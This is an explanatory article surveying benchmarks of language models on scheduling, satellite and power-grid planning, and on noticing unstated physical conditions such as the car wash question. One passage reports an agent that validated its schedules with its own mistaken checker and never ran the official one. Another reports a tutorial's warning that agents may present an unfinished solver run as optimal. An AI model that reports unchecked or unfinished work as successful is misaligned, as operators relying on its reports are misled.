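If the only rules are about the order of jobs, a program can find a valid schedule quickly by repeatedly picking any job whose predecessors it has already placed. Adding shared resources and deadlines makes the problem NP-complete. A program can still check a proposed schedule quickly, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every case.

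### Adding rules one at a time

*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) tested nine models on scheduling problems made harder one rule at a time. A program sorted the jobs into two to five layers, then added rules that a job in one layer must finish before a job in a later layer starts. The number of these rules rose from one at level 1 to 200 at level 200. The program skipped any rule that already followed from the others.

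The researchers then added three other kinds of rule to five-layer problems: periods when a resource was unavailable, earliest start times and deadlines, and pairs of jobs that could not overlap. A final set applied similar rules to a move between two data centres, in which workers had to shut down, unrack, transport, install and test each rack of servers with a single forklift. Each level had ten problems, and a conventional solver had confirmed that all had a valid schedule. The models had one attempt and no tools. The table shows the first level at which each model solved fewer than seven of the ten problems.

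| Model | Order rules only, five layers | All four kinds of rule | Data-centre move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | above 200 | above 200 | 95 |
| o3 | above 200 | above 200 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | above 200 | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The best models had little trouble with long chains of order rules but did worse when problems mixed different kinds of rule. Grok 4 solved 98% of the problems with only order rules and 49% of the rest, while GPT-5 solved 98% and 85%. Success on the abstract problems did not reliably carry over to the data-centre move, where o3 fell below seven out of ten at level 49, which it never did on the abstract version.

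The breaking points in the table make the collapse look more sudden than it was, because one unlucky level can determine a model's breaking point. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem, whatever the level, would have a 12% chance of solving six or fewer at any given level, so on average it would reach its breaking point around level eight.

Jain and Wetter also recorded which kind of rule each invalid schedule broke. Order errors made up 94% of o3's failures and 68% of GPT-5's. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often overlapped two jobs that had to stay apart, in 48% and 45% of their failures respectively. Overloading a resource or using it while it was unavailable accounted for at most about 11% of any model's failures.

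These shares do not show which kind of rule is hardest, because the problems contain many more rules of some kinds than of others. One sample problem with 12 jobs lists 49 pairs that cannot overlap but only three periods of downtime. The counts also include problems that have only order rules, so no other kind of rule could be broken in them. A model can also break one rule while trying to follow another. If it delays a job to avoid a period of downtime but doesn't move the next job, the checker records an order error.

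The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested thirteen models, most of them newer, on 1,132 problems involving machine shops, projects, nurses' rotas and university timetables. The models again had to write the whole schedule without tools. GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule for 56% of the problems and Gemini 3 Flash for 30%. The average across the thirteen models was 15%.

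GPT-5.5 solved at least 96% of the machine-shop problems at every difficulty level. On the basic project-scheduling problems, which resemble the three-job example, it solved 57% of the easy ones, 23% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. These problems ask for the shortest schedule but set no deadline, so a model could have avoided every capacity error by running one job at a time in a legal order, like the third schedule in the example. The failures more likely came from overlapping jobs to save time and miscounting their combined resource needs than from difficulty in finding a feasible schedule.

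Some other models' low scores may reflect their settings more than their ability. GPT-5.4, for example, solved only 4% of the problems. Sharma and Sharma ran models with their default settings and note that longer reasoning might help. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2025, and they do not show that models have become worse at scheduling.

How a problem was described also affected the results. GPT-5.5 found feasible schedules for 84% of 470 problems when they were described plainly, but for 61.5% of the same problems when the researchers reordered the rules and changed the names and phrasing. For five weaker models, reordering the rules alone changed the number of violations by more than chance would explain.

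### Deliveries and factory orders

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that read more like requests from an office or a warehouse. Its evaluation set has 467 tasks from more than 30 types of planning. The rules for delivery tasks cover vehicle capacity, customers' time windows, drivers' working hours, loading time and restrictions on carrying chilled and ordinary goods together. Harder versions add a road closure, a broken-down vehicle or a late order. In tasks about sharing out supplies, the plan must give each recipient a guaranteed minimum without exceeding the total stock.

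Each task has a checklist, and a judge model marks every item as passed or failed. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting passed 92% of the individual items but passed the whole checklist on only 63% of tasks. At the medium setting, it passed the whole checklist on 58% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 53%, and the weakest small models on none. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 69% of the tasks about allocating materials. On power dispatch, success rates ranged from 7% to 54% among the models compared by task type.

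Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap between 92% and 63% as a sign that models handle local requirements but fail to combine them into a consistent plan. Errors that accumulate across separate checks could produce much the same gap. If a plan has a 92.35% chance of passing each of six independent checks, it passes all six 62% of the time. The lower figure is the one that matters to whoever has to carry out the plan, because a delivery round that breaks only the limit on the driver's hours is still unacceptable.

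One published failure shows how hard it can be to classify an error. A workshop runs two shifts a day for three days and can make 12 batches per shift, or 72 in total. Six orders need 70 batches and 556 kg of raw material. Deliveries of 188, 194 and 174 kg arrive on the three mornings, exactly the amount needed. The model's plan finished 69 batches and left one batch late.

Zhao and colleagues also fault the plan for using 177 kg on the third day, when only 174 kg arrived. But 183 kg was available, because the plan had used only 185 of the 194 kg delivered on the second day and the task does not forbid keeping leftovers. The plan's mistake was leaving a slot empty in the second night shift. The spare 9 kg was exactly enough to make one batch of the fifth order then, which would have freed a slot on the third day for the batch that was late. The plan broke no physical limit, but it was worse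 than the best plan because the task asks the planner to minimise late batches.

An error like this in a checklist can cause a feasible plan to be recorded as a violation. People reviewed the generated tasks before use and had to correct the source information in 14% of one audited batch. The individual scores are less certain than those from a program that computes each limit.

### Wrong sums, forgotten limits and poor plans

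A planner can get the three-job problem wrong in several ways. It might add up the workers incorrectly and conclude that A and B can run at the same time. It might write a correct schedule, then move B earlier to finish sooner without rechecking the crew limit. Or it might run the jobs one at a time, which breaks no limit but takes seven hours instead of five. A calculator would prevent the first error. Catching the second requires checking the whole plan after each change, and fixing the third requires searching for a faster schedule.

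Zhao and colleagues assigned each failed plan one main cause. For GPT-5.4, the cause was a wrong calculation or assignment in 65.5% of failures, an omitted constraint in 15%, and a failure to track changes in the situation in 11%. Across all the models they analysed, wrong calculations or assignments accounted for 61% to 84% of failures. This category includes poor scheduling and allocation choices as well as arithmetic errors, so the figures don't show that most failures were arithmetic errors. In the workshop example, the model's totals for material and batches were correct, but it put the batches in the wrong shifts.

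GPT-5.4 did worse on longer tasks. It completed 64% of the tasks with the shortest prompts and 51% of those with the longest, and 63% of tasks with two to six checks but 40% of those with 15 or more. Forgetting limits would produce this pattern, but so would any other kind of error, because a longer task has more places to make one.

*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) gives better evidence of forgetting. It tested five models on scheduling household appliances for when electricity was cheap. The tests included deadlines, caps on household power and requests that could not be met. In some runs, a model explained a deadline correctly and then committed a final schedule that broke it. Someone who read only the explanation would have missed the error.

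Feasible schedules can also be very poor. In Sharma and Sharma's study, half of GPT-5.5's feasible schedules for plainly worded problems were within 4.3% of the best known score, but the average gap was 747% because a few schedules were many times worse than the best. A feasibility rate counts these the same as the schedules that came close to the best.

### Satellites, antennas and orbits

The scheduling problems state how long each job takes and what it needs, but a satellite planner must work out many of those numbers from physics. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test first released as AstroReason-Bench, gave five AI agents satellite planning problems, along with two hours, a computer, scientific software and a program that checked their plans. Each agent was a language model with software that let it read files, write code and run it.

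The test covers seven types of mission, each with five cases. The table shows the highest average score among the agents and among specialised solvers. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an invalid plan scores 0.

| Mission | What the plan decides | Best agent | Score | Best solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth observation | Which satellite photographs which target, and when | GPT-5.4 | 72.91 | 75.95 |
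| SatNet | How spacecraft share ground antennas | GPT-5.4 | 69.45 | 61.59 |
| SPOT-5 | Which photographs to take with limited memory | GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 | 61.92 | 60.92 |
| Stereo imaging | Matching views of a target from two angles | GPT-5.4 | 68.91 | 96.05 |
| Regional coverage | Which strips of ground to photograph | Kimi K2.6 | 73.15 | 86.44 |
| Revisit constellation | Orbits and observations that keep gaps between visits short | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.50 | 70.98 |
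| Relay constellation | Extra satellites and links to carry messages | GPT-5.4 | 64.91 | 61.79 |

To check an observation, the program first computes the satellite's future position. For existing satellites, it starts from published orbital data. For satellites the agent designed, it uses a gravity model that includes the Earth's equatorial bulge. It then converts the position to coordinates that rotate with the Earth and tests whether the target is in view and within the camera's range of angles.

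The satellite also needs time to turn between targets. For a large turn, the minimum time is

T = Δθ/ω + ω/α

where Δθ is the angle, ω is the fastest turning rate and α is the greatest angular acceleration. The second term accounts for speeding up and slowing down. A satellite that can turn at 1° per second and accelerate at 0.5° per second squared needs 30 + 2 = 32 seconds to turn 30°, plus time to settle before taking a picture. A plan that allows only 30 seconds would fail.

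Three of the mission types include a battery. The checker updates its charge in short steps:

new charge = min(capacity, old charge + (charging power − load) × seconds/3600)

Charge is in watt-hours and power is in watts. The charge may never fall below zero. The right-hand side is capped because a full battery cannot store more energy. Suppose a satellite with a full 50 Wh battery collects a surplus of 30 Wh in sunlight and then needs 60 Wh in the Earth's shadow. The surplus is lost, so the battery runs out. Without the cap, the calculation would wrongly show 80 Wh available. The rule requires no reserve, so a plan that ends with an almost empty battery still passes.

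In the SPOT-5 cases that span several orbits, every photograph uses some of the recorder's memory, and the total may not exceed 200 units. In the relay missions, each satellite and ground station can keep only a limited number of links open. Antenna schedules must include time to set up and take down each connection, when the antenna is busy but carries no data.

GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 submitted valid plans in all 35 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34, Claude Opus 4.6 in 26 and MiniMax M2.7 in 23. The best agents beat the solvers on four of the seven mission types, by one to eight points. On SatNet, GPT-5.4 left less of the requested antenna time unmet than a conventional optimiser or a program trained for the task. The solvers did clearly better on stereo imaging and regional coverage, where the shapes and overlaps of images matter most.

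These comparisons have wide uncertainty. The agents' score in each row is the best of five systems on five cases, and GPT-5.4's 95% interval on stereo imaging runs from 34 to 94. The solvers are not guaranteed to find the best plan, so beating them shows that an agent can match good existing methods on some missions, but not that its plans are close to optimal.

### Valid plans that achieve nothing

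The five agents were supposed to submit 175 plans in total. Of these, 12.6% were invalid and another 9.1% were valid but scored zero. Some of the valid plans that scored zero added relay satellites that carried no messages. An empty schedule breaks no limit, so a checker that tests only limits will accept it even though it achieves nothing.

Claude Opus 4.6 submitted five effectively empty schedules for regional coverage. It had read the data files without the full task description and had invented the name "roll_angle_deg" for a setting that the real format calls "roll_deg". It then wrote its own checking program with the same wrong name, and a schedule of 64 actions passed. The official checker recognised none of those actions. Claude never ran that checker in any of the five cases, although it was available.

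Even so, these schedules scored about 21 out of 100. The scoring formula gives up to 15 points for using few actions and up to 15 for leaving charge in the battery, and a satellite that takes no pictures does well on both. Wang and colleagues separately report the area covered, which was zero.

Kimi K2.6 made a different mistake on stereo imaging, where it scored 0.25. Its observations were valid, but it measured the sideways camera angle in the opposite direction from the checker, so the images fell on the wrong side of the satellite's path and did not overlap. When the researchers reversed the sign of that angle in two of the plans, coverage rose from 2% to 89% in one and from 1% to 97% in the other. A real satellite would have photographed the wrong ground without raising any error. The failure was partly due to the task's documentation, which did not make the direction clear.

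### Keeping a power network in balance

The limits on an electricity network interact. Generators must supply as much power as people use at every moment. Each line overheats if it carries too much power, and because electricity spreads over every available route, moving demand from one city to another can overload a line between two other cities. A generator's ramp rate limits how fast its output can change. If a plant runs at 100 MW and can change by 40 MW an hour, it cannot supply 180 MW an hour later, even if that amount would meet demand.

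Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAtlas*, asked models to plan 24 hours of operation for a standard test power network with 73 junctions and 120 lines. The plan had to set the output of five generators and assign 37 computing jobs to four data centres. The job assignments change where power is needed, so the two parts of the plan depend on each other.

A program then calculated the smallest amount of unserved demand, surplus generation and line overload that the plan would leave in each hour. It added these to a measure of the computing limits that the plan broke. On one high-demand day, the total was 446 MWh for GPT-5.5, 543 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5,234 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.5's total is equivalent to exceeding the limits by nearly 19 MW all day. Plans from all eight leading models broke the limits by large amounts, but one day is too little evidence to rank the models.

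Training on solved examples, followed by rewards from an automatic scorer, cut the average violations of three small models by 89% to 98%, to between 189 and 217 MWh. But none of the three produced a plan that passed every check in any of the 40 cases. For one of them, unserved demand made up 73% of the remaining violation and line overload 1%. A conventional solver given 20 seconds per case passed the same checks in up to 40 of 40 cases.

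The fall in average violations is therefore a poor measure of feasibility, because a plan that reduces a power shortage without eliminating it is still infeasible. The checks also examined each hour separately and did not cover ramp rates, minimum running times or reserve capacity, so a plan that passed could still require a generator to change its output faster than it can.

### Letting the agent write code or call a solver

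Most of the scheduling and power results come from models that had to write the numbers of the plan themselves, and few engineers would work that way. A model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, and once it has written a limit into a program, the program applies that limit to every hour and every vehicle. A solver can also search far more plans than a model could write out.

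A model that writes code still has to translate every rule correctly. This was a weak point when Huang, Mohan and colleagues had models describe Blocksworld problems for a solver. The space agents, however, could test and correct their programs. On a revisit mission, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own model of satellite motion, which differed slightly from the checker's. The checker rejected one observation because the camera angle was 30.041°, just over the 30° limit. Claude then changed its calculations to match the checker's and produced a valid plan with a high score. In the regional coverage cases, it never ran the official checker, so it could not discover its mistake this way.

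This help would be weaker on a real mission, because a real battery or camera may not behave exactly as a simulator predicts. In the tests, the agents could query the same kind of checker that was later used to score them, and adjust a plan until it passed. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had perfect validity records, which is evidence that they could satisfy a checker they were able to consult.

Using a solver also creates new risks. The solver may stop before finding an answer, and the agent may misreport this as success. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, says the most damaging type of error in such work is reporting an unfinished calculation as optimal. It recommends recording the worst violation or remaining error even when a plan passes, so that operators can see how close the plan is to a limit.

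A solver can also correctly solve a mistranslated problem. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) therefore checks each finished schedule against the original problem rather than relying on the solver's report. If the model left out the crew limit when translating the three-job problem, the solver would start A and B together and correctly report the best answer to the problem it received. Only a check against the original crew of four would catch the error.

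Correct calculations can still lead to bad advice. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four agents used established grid software for three planning tasks, and all did well overall. One task was to find the equipment failures that would harm the network most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the failures after which no operating plan could satisfy the network's limits. The agents also prioritized higher costs over these infeasible cases because the prompt mentioned cost first. A power engineer would know that an infeasible case can mean a blackout, which is far worse than higher costs, but the prompt did not include this information.

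## Tests of whether models notice an unstated physical condition

Nobody told the grid agents that avoiding a blackout mattered more than saving money, but the models behind them could probably have explained this if asked. Knowing a physical fact and noticing that it matters to the task at hand are different abilities, so they need separate tests. Exam-style physics questions test knowledge, and some models that do well on them still fail everyday requests that require noticing an unstated condition.

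### Physics with every condition stated

Until recently, published scores suggested that even the best models were weak at advanced physics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physics faculty and graduate researchers to find out whether the models or the tests were at fault. The reviewers checked questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. All the questions had a definite final answer. The reviewers sorted the apparent failures into wrong answers to sound questions, right answers that had been marked wrong, and flaws in the question or its official answer.

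Of 308 cases, 194 were flaws in the benchmark, 95 were grading errors and 19 were the model's errors. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over repeated attempts, before and after the corrections. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many fields.

| Benchmark | Questions, before and after | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Benchmark flaws | Grading errors | Model errors |
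|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Some of the grading errors were elementary. In a PHYBench problem about a rope around three balls, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The official answer, √6P/18, is equal to this, but the grading program compared the form of the two expressions and gave no credit.

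Some of the increases are weaker evidence than others. For the first four benchmarks in the table, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and removed the flawed ones. Removing failed questions raises a score even if no answer changes. On HLE-Physics, the original score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 right answers. The same number right out of the remaining 116 questions would be 82%, slightly more than the corrected score. The gain on this benchmark therefore depends on whether the physicists were right that the 86 questions they removed were flawed.

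The results on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt are more convincing because the physicists repaired flawed questions where they could. They also derived their own answers to the CritPt problems because they had no access to the official ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the 56 CritPt problems they checked, with the original wording, so the published score seems to have been low mostly because of the grading. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each CritPt problem. The physicists still found flaws in 21 of the 56.

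Many of the repairs added a missing assumption. One CritPt question required an energy but didn't specify which of two conventions for quantum spin to use, and the choice changes the result by a factor of four. Adding the convention is fair in an exam, but the corrected scores then measure how well a model reasons when it is given every assumption it needs, which people who ask for a delivery plan rarely provide.

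Some of the remaining errors did involve a condition the model should have checked for itself. In one question, a projectile explodes in flight, and GPT-5.6 Sol used a rule about the centre of mass to work out where the fragments landed. The rule describes all the fragments at a single instant, but they can land at different times. The model made this mistake in all four attempts.

### The car wash question

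In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Several later tests used a distance of 100 metres.

The advice to walk to a car wash leads to a latent failure, since a person can still make the walk, just as a cook can still use a dirty knife. It is also a case of McCarthy's qualification problem, though a mild one, because the missing condition follows directly from the goal, unlike a remote possibility such as a leaking boat.

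Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, asked 53 of them the question. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026) reports that 11 answered correctly on a single try. When the tester asked each model ten times, only five were consistently right, as felix089 reported in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never were. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% correctly said to drive, so a quick reader can miss the condition too, but most people did better than most of the models.

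### How distance competes with the goal

A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close a model came to the other answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore measured how strongly seven openly available models leaned each way. They read the probability that each model gave to the words "walk" and "drive" and computed

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A score of 0 means that walking and driving are equally likely answers, +3 means that walking is about 20 times as likely as driving, and −3 means the reverse. The researchers tested 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both the car wash and a coffee shop, which a customer can visit without a car. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance, while its score for the coffee shop would start positive and fall as the distance increases.

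In all seven models, the car wash score instead fell with distance much as the coffee score did, but it started lower. The table shows four of the models. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba and the GPT-OSS models from OpenAI.

| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m | Score for car wash, 10 m | Average difference | First tested distance at which it favours driving for coffee | Same, for the car wash |
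|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

Li and colleagues conclude that the condition shifts the decision by a roughly constant amount but doesn't settle it. The models treat the goal of washing the car as one reason to drive, which a short distance can outweigh. Qwen3-32B, for example, favours walking when the car wash is one kilometre away and driving when it is two kilometres away.

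GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving in the original question, but the condition moved its score by 2.5 on average, less than it moved Qwen3-32B's. GPT-OSS-120B got the answer right because it had hardly any preference for walking, even to a coffee shop ten metres away. Someone who saw only its answer would reasonably but wrongly assume that it had treated the car's presence as decisive.

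The difference between coffee and the car wash varied more than "roughly constant" suggests. For Qwen3-4B, it was 13.9 at ten metres but 10.1 on average. The high correlation the researchers cite between the two curves is weak evidence of a constant difference, because any two curves that fall with distance tend to correlate, even if the gap between them changes. The data support the weaker conclusion that none of the models treated the condition as decisive. The scores also reflect only a first inclination, because the researchers read them before the models could write any reasoning.

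The pattern was the same for errands to fill the tank at a petrol station or replace a flat tyre. The tyre question is a poor test, though, because the answer scored as correct is to drive. Driving on a flat tyre can ruin the wheel, and the researchers themselves list it elsewhere as an example of a plan with an unmet precondition.

### Pairs of questions that differ by one fact

A model that always recommends the car can also get the car wash question right, but it would give the same advice to someone who only wanted to buy a gift card there. To distinguish understanding from caution, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They had five people rate each version and kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed on the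 best action in both versions and the edit reversed their choice.

The measure is selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when the condition applies, and p_R is how often it does so after the edit removes the condition. A model that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0. The table shows six of the ten models tested. The last column covers the 16 pairs in which an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash.

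| Model | Right when the condition applies (%) | Demanding action when it does not (%) | Selectivity | Right when an object must be present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.88 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.82 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 23 | 0.71 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.61 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.41 | 28 |
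| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 0.87 | |

All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed present ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but it chose the demanding action in 18% of the cases that didn't need it. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings determined which pairs stayed in the test.

Of the two errors, only walking when the car is needed makes a plan infeasible. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel but still gets the card, whereas someone who walks to a garage for new tyres can't have them fitted because the car isn't there. When the researchers asked whether to walk across the street for new tyres, models said to drive only 46% of the time on average.

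Questions about an object's presence account for most of the missed conditions. The ten models together got 73% of these questions right, compared with 92% to almost 100% for other kinds of condition, such as a shop that is closed or does not offer the service. On an earlier, looser set of 500 prompts, 14 models similarly averaged 62% on presence and 82% to 93% on the other kinds.

### Impossible requests full of numbers

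*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term salience bias for the tendency to work with prominent but irrelevant details, especially numbers, and overlook what the task requires. Its test consists of 1,145 requests that cannot succeed as stated, with added numbers that might prompt a model to start calculating. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not supply a plan that ignored it.

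Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 55% of requests. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 46%, and eight models were below 30%. Performance fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose.

These rates don't indicate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. While building the test, Wu and colleagues tried each request on a strong model, kept the ones it failed and rewrote the ones it handled correctly. The test also contains no feasible requests, so it cannot show whether a model wrongly objects to them.

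The most useful result separates failing to mention the problem from mentioning it and then giving a plan that ignores it. Claude Opus 4.6 did the first in 41% of requests and the second in another 13%. For GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, the figures were 29% and 44%.

### Stating the task before answering

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, looked for instructions that would lead a model to answer the car wash question correctly. The study tested only that question, on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials for each prompt.

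| Instructions given with the question | Answered "drive" (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 30 |
| Adviser, plus describe the situation, task, action and result in turn | 85 |
| Adviser, facts and the four steps | 95 |
| All of these, plus further background | 100 |

The model was given facts, including that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, but still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. The four steps added no facts, but with them the model succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. Jo attributes this to the second step, which makes the model write down the task before choosing an action. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials, and as getting a person there in the three failures.

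The improvement did not carry over to a working product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the four steps to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials. When Jo put the same steps inside a job-interview coaching program's prompt of more than 60 lines, accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 trials each.

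Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one informal test, the response began by recommending walking, then went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

The explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing those instructions. The long prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate, which may have mattered as much as its length. Because there was no trial of Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, it is unclear how much they contributed to the perfect score.

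In broader tests, changing the prompt did little to help. Li and colleagues asked four models to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt reliably improved selectivity, by four points. Nearly all the conditions GPT-5.4 missed were in questions about presence, so it had the most room to improve there. None of the prompts raised its score on questions with a hidden condition by more than half a point, and asking it to list conditions made it apply conditions that were absent five points more often.

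The answer format may be partly responsible. Each response had to give the choice on its first line, so a model that did no separate reasoning beforehand would have listed the conditions only after choosing. Jo suspects that this same order caused the failures in the coaching program.

Wu and colleagues report large gains from prompts that tell a model to check feasibility first. But their test included no feasible requests, so they could not measure whether those prompts also led the models to reject plans that would have worked.

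### Whether a famous question still tests anything

Opper published its results four days after the Mastodon post, too soon for the models to have learned the answer from the discussion. Newer models, however, may have trained on some of the many pages that explain the trick. Even so, chorrocks reported in *The Carwash Test, Part II* in May 2026 that most models still failed, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

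There seem to be no published results on the question, or on fresh variants of it, for models released since the middle of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both did well in the physics audit, but it is unknown whether they would tell the car's owner to drive. If one of them did, that would now be only weak evidence that it had noticed the unstated condition, since it could have memorised the answer, but advice to walk would still suggest that it had missed the condition.

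Even without memorisation, one question is a poor measure of how well a model notices unstated conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question in all ten of Opper's trials and all 20 of Jo's trials with no instructions, but it correctly answered 69% of the CORE-100 questions about presence.

New pairs solve part of this problem. A model that had only memorised "drive" would also tell the person buying a gift card to drive, and this would show in its selectivity. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all 16 scenarios about presence, which a single memorised answer cannot explain. It may still have learned to answer more cautiously whenever a question mentions a short distance, and its 18% rate of unnecessary caution is consistent with that. Pairs also lose their value once they are public, so testers have to keep writing new ones.

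### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model might recommend walking because it doesn't know that the car has to be at the car wash, or because it knows this but doesn't use it. Jo's first study supports the second explanation. The four steps included no physical facts, yet they raised accuracy from 0% to 85%. When Jo asked the model how the car would get washed if its owner walked, it corrected 95% of the wrong answers it had given without instructions. That question nearly gives away the answer, but it would help little if the model didn't know how car washes work.

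Wu and colleagues also conclude that the knowledge is present but suppressed. They retested four models on the requests where the models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway. When the researchers pointed out the problem explicitly, or asked about the physical fact on its own, the models gave the right response more than 90% of the time. The researchers did not retest the requests where a model never raised the problem, which made up 60% of the whole test for DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment cannot show whether the knowledge was suppressed or missing in those cases.

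CORE-100 included versions with the prerequisite stated outright, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry. On these versions, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and all ten models reached at least 95%. The added clause could have supplied a missing fact or drawn attention to a known one, so the result fits either explanation. It does show that models usually act on a condition when the prompt states it. Jo's facts about the driveway helped much less, perhaps because they included the car's location but not the need to move it.

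When models miss conditions as ordinary as these, the better explanation is that they have the relevant knowledge but give it too little weight. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the goal of washing the car pushed every model towards driving, but usually not far enough. With specialised conditions, models may lack the knowledge itself. For example, a model could fail to plan for a battery's loss of range in the cold because it doesn't know how large the loss is, and none of these tests would detect that.

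Better physics scores will not necessarily fix the problem if models fail mostly because they don't use what they know. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model that took both the physics audit and CORE-100. Its corrected CritPt score of 55% was the lowest of the three leading commercial models in the audit, but it answered every question about an object's presence correctly. One model is too few to show how the two abilities are related, and nobody has yet published results on both tests for a larger group.

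## Household plans run step by step in a simulator

The car wash question has one unstated condition, which applies from the start. In a longer task, the plan's own actions can create new conditions. For example, cutting raw chicken on a clean board makes the board unsafe for salad. A checker has to track these new conditions to catch plans that violate them.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) runs plans step by step in a text-based kitchen with 262 objects and 77 actions, such as "grab", "wash" and "freeze". GPT-5.4 drafted most of the kitchen's rules, and the researchers corrected them by hand. They took 100 cooking tasks from the how-to sites wikiHow and Instructables, ranging from yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes, and asked six language models to write a complete plan for each. The tasks average about 27 actions.

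### How a cutting board spoils a salad

The kitchen's rules follow the pattern of PDDL, in which actions have preconditions. Grabbing an object, for example, requires empty hands. Like a validator, the simulator checks these preconditions and records each unmet one as an immediate failure. It also tracks changes that no precondition mentions, such as contamination. Raw meat contaminates any surface it touches, and that surface contaminates the next food placed on it.

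| Action | Preconditions met | Cutting board afterwards | Chicken afterwards | Vegetables afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | clean | raw | clean |
| Slice the chicken on the board | yes | contaminated | raw | clean |
| Cook the chicken | yes | contaminated | cooked | clean |
| Chop the vegetables on the board | yes | contaminated | cooked | contaminated |
| Serve the chicken with the salad | yes | contaminated | cooked | contaminated |

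When the plan ends, the program checks the final state for contaminated, undercooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on, and counts each one as a latent failure. In the example, the chicken passes because the cook heated it after it touched the board, but the vegetables fail.

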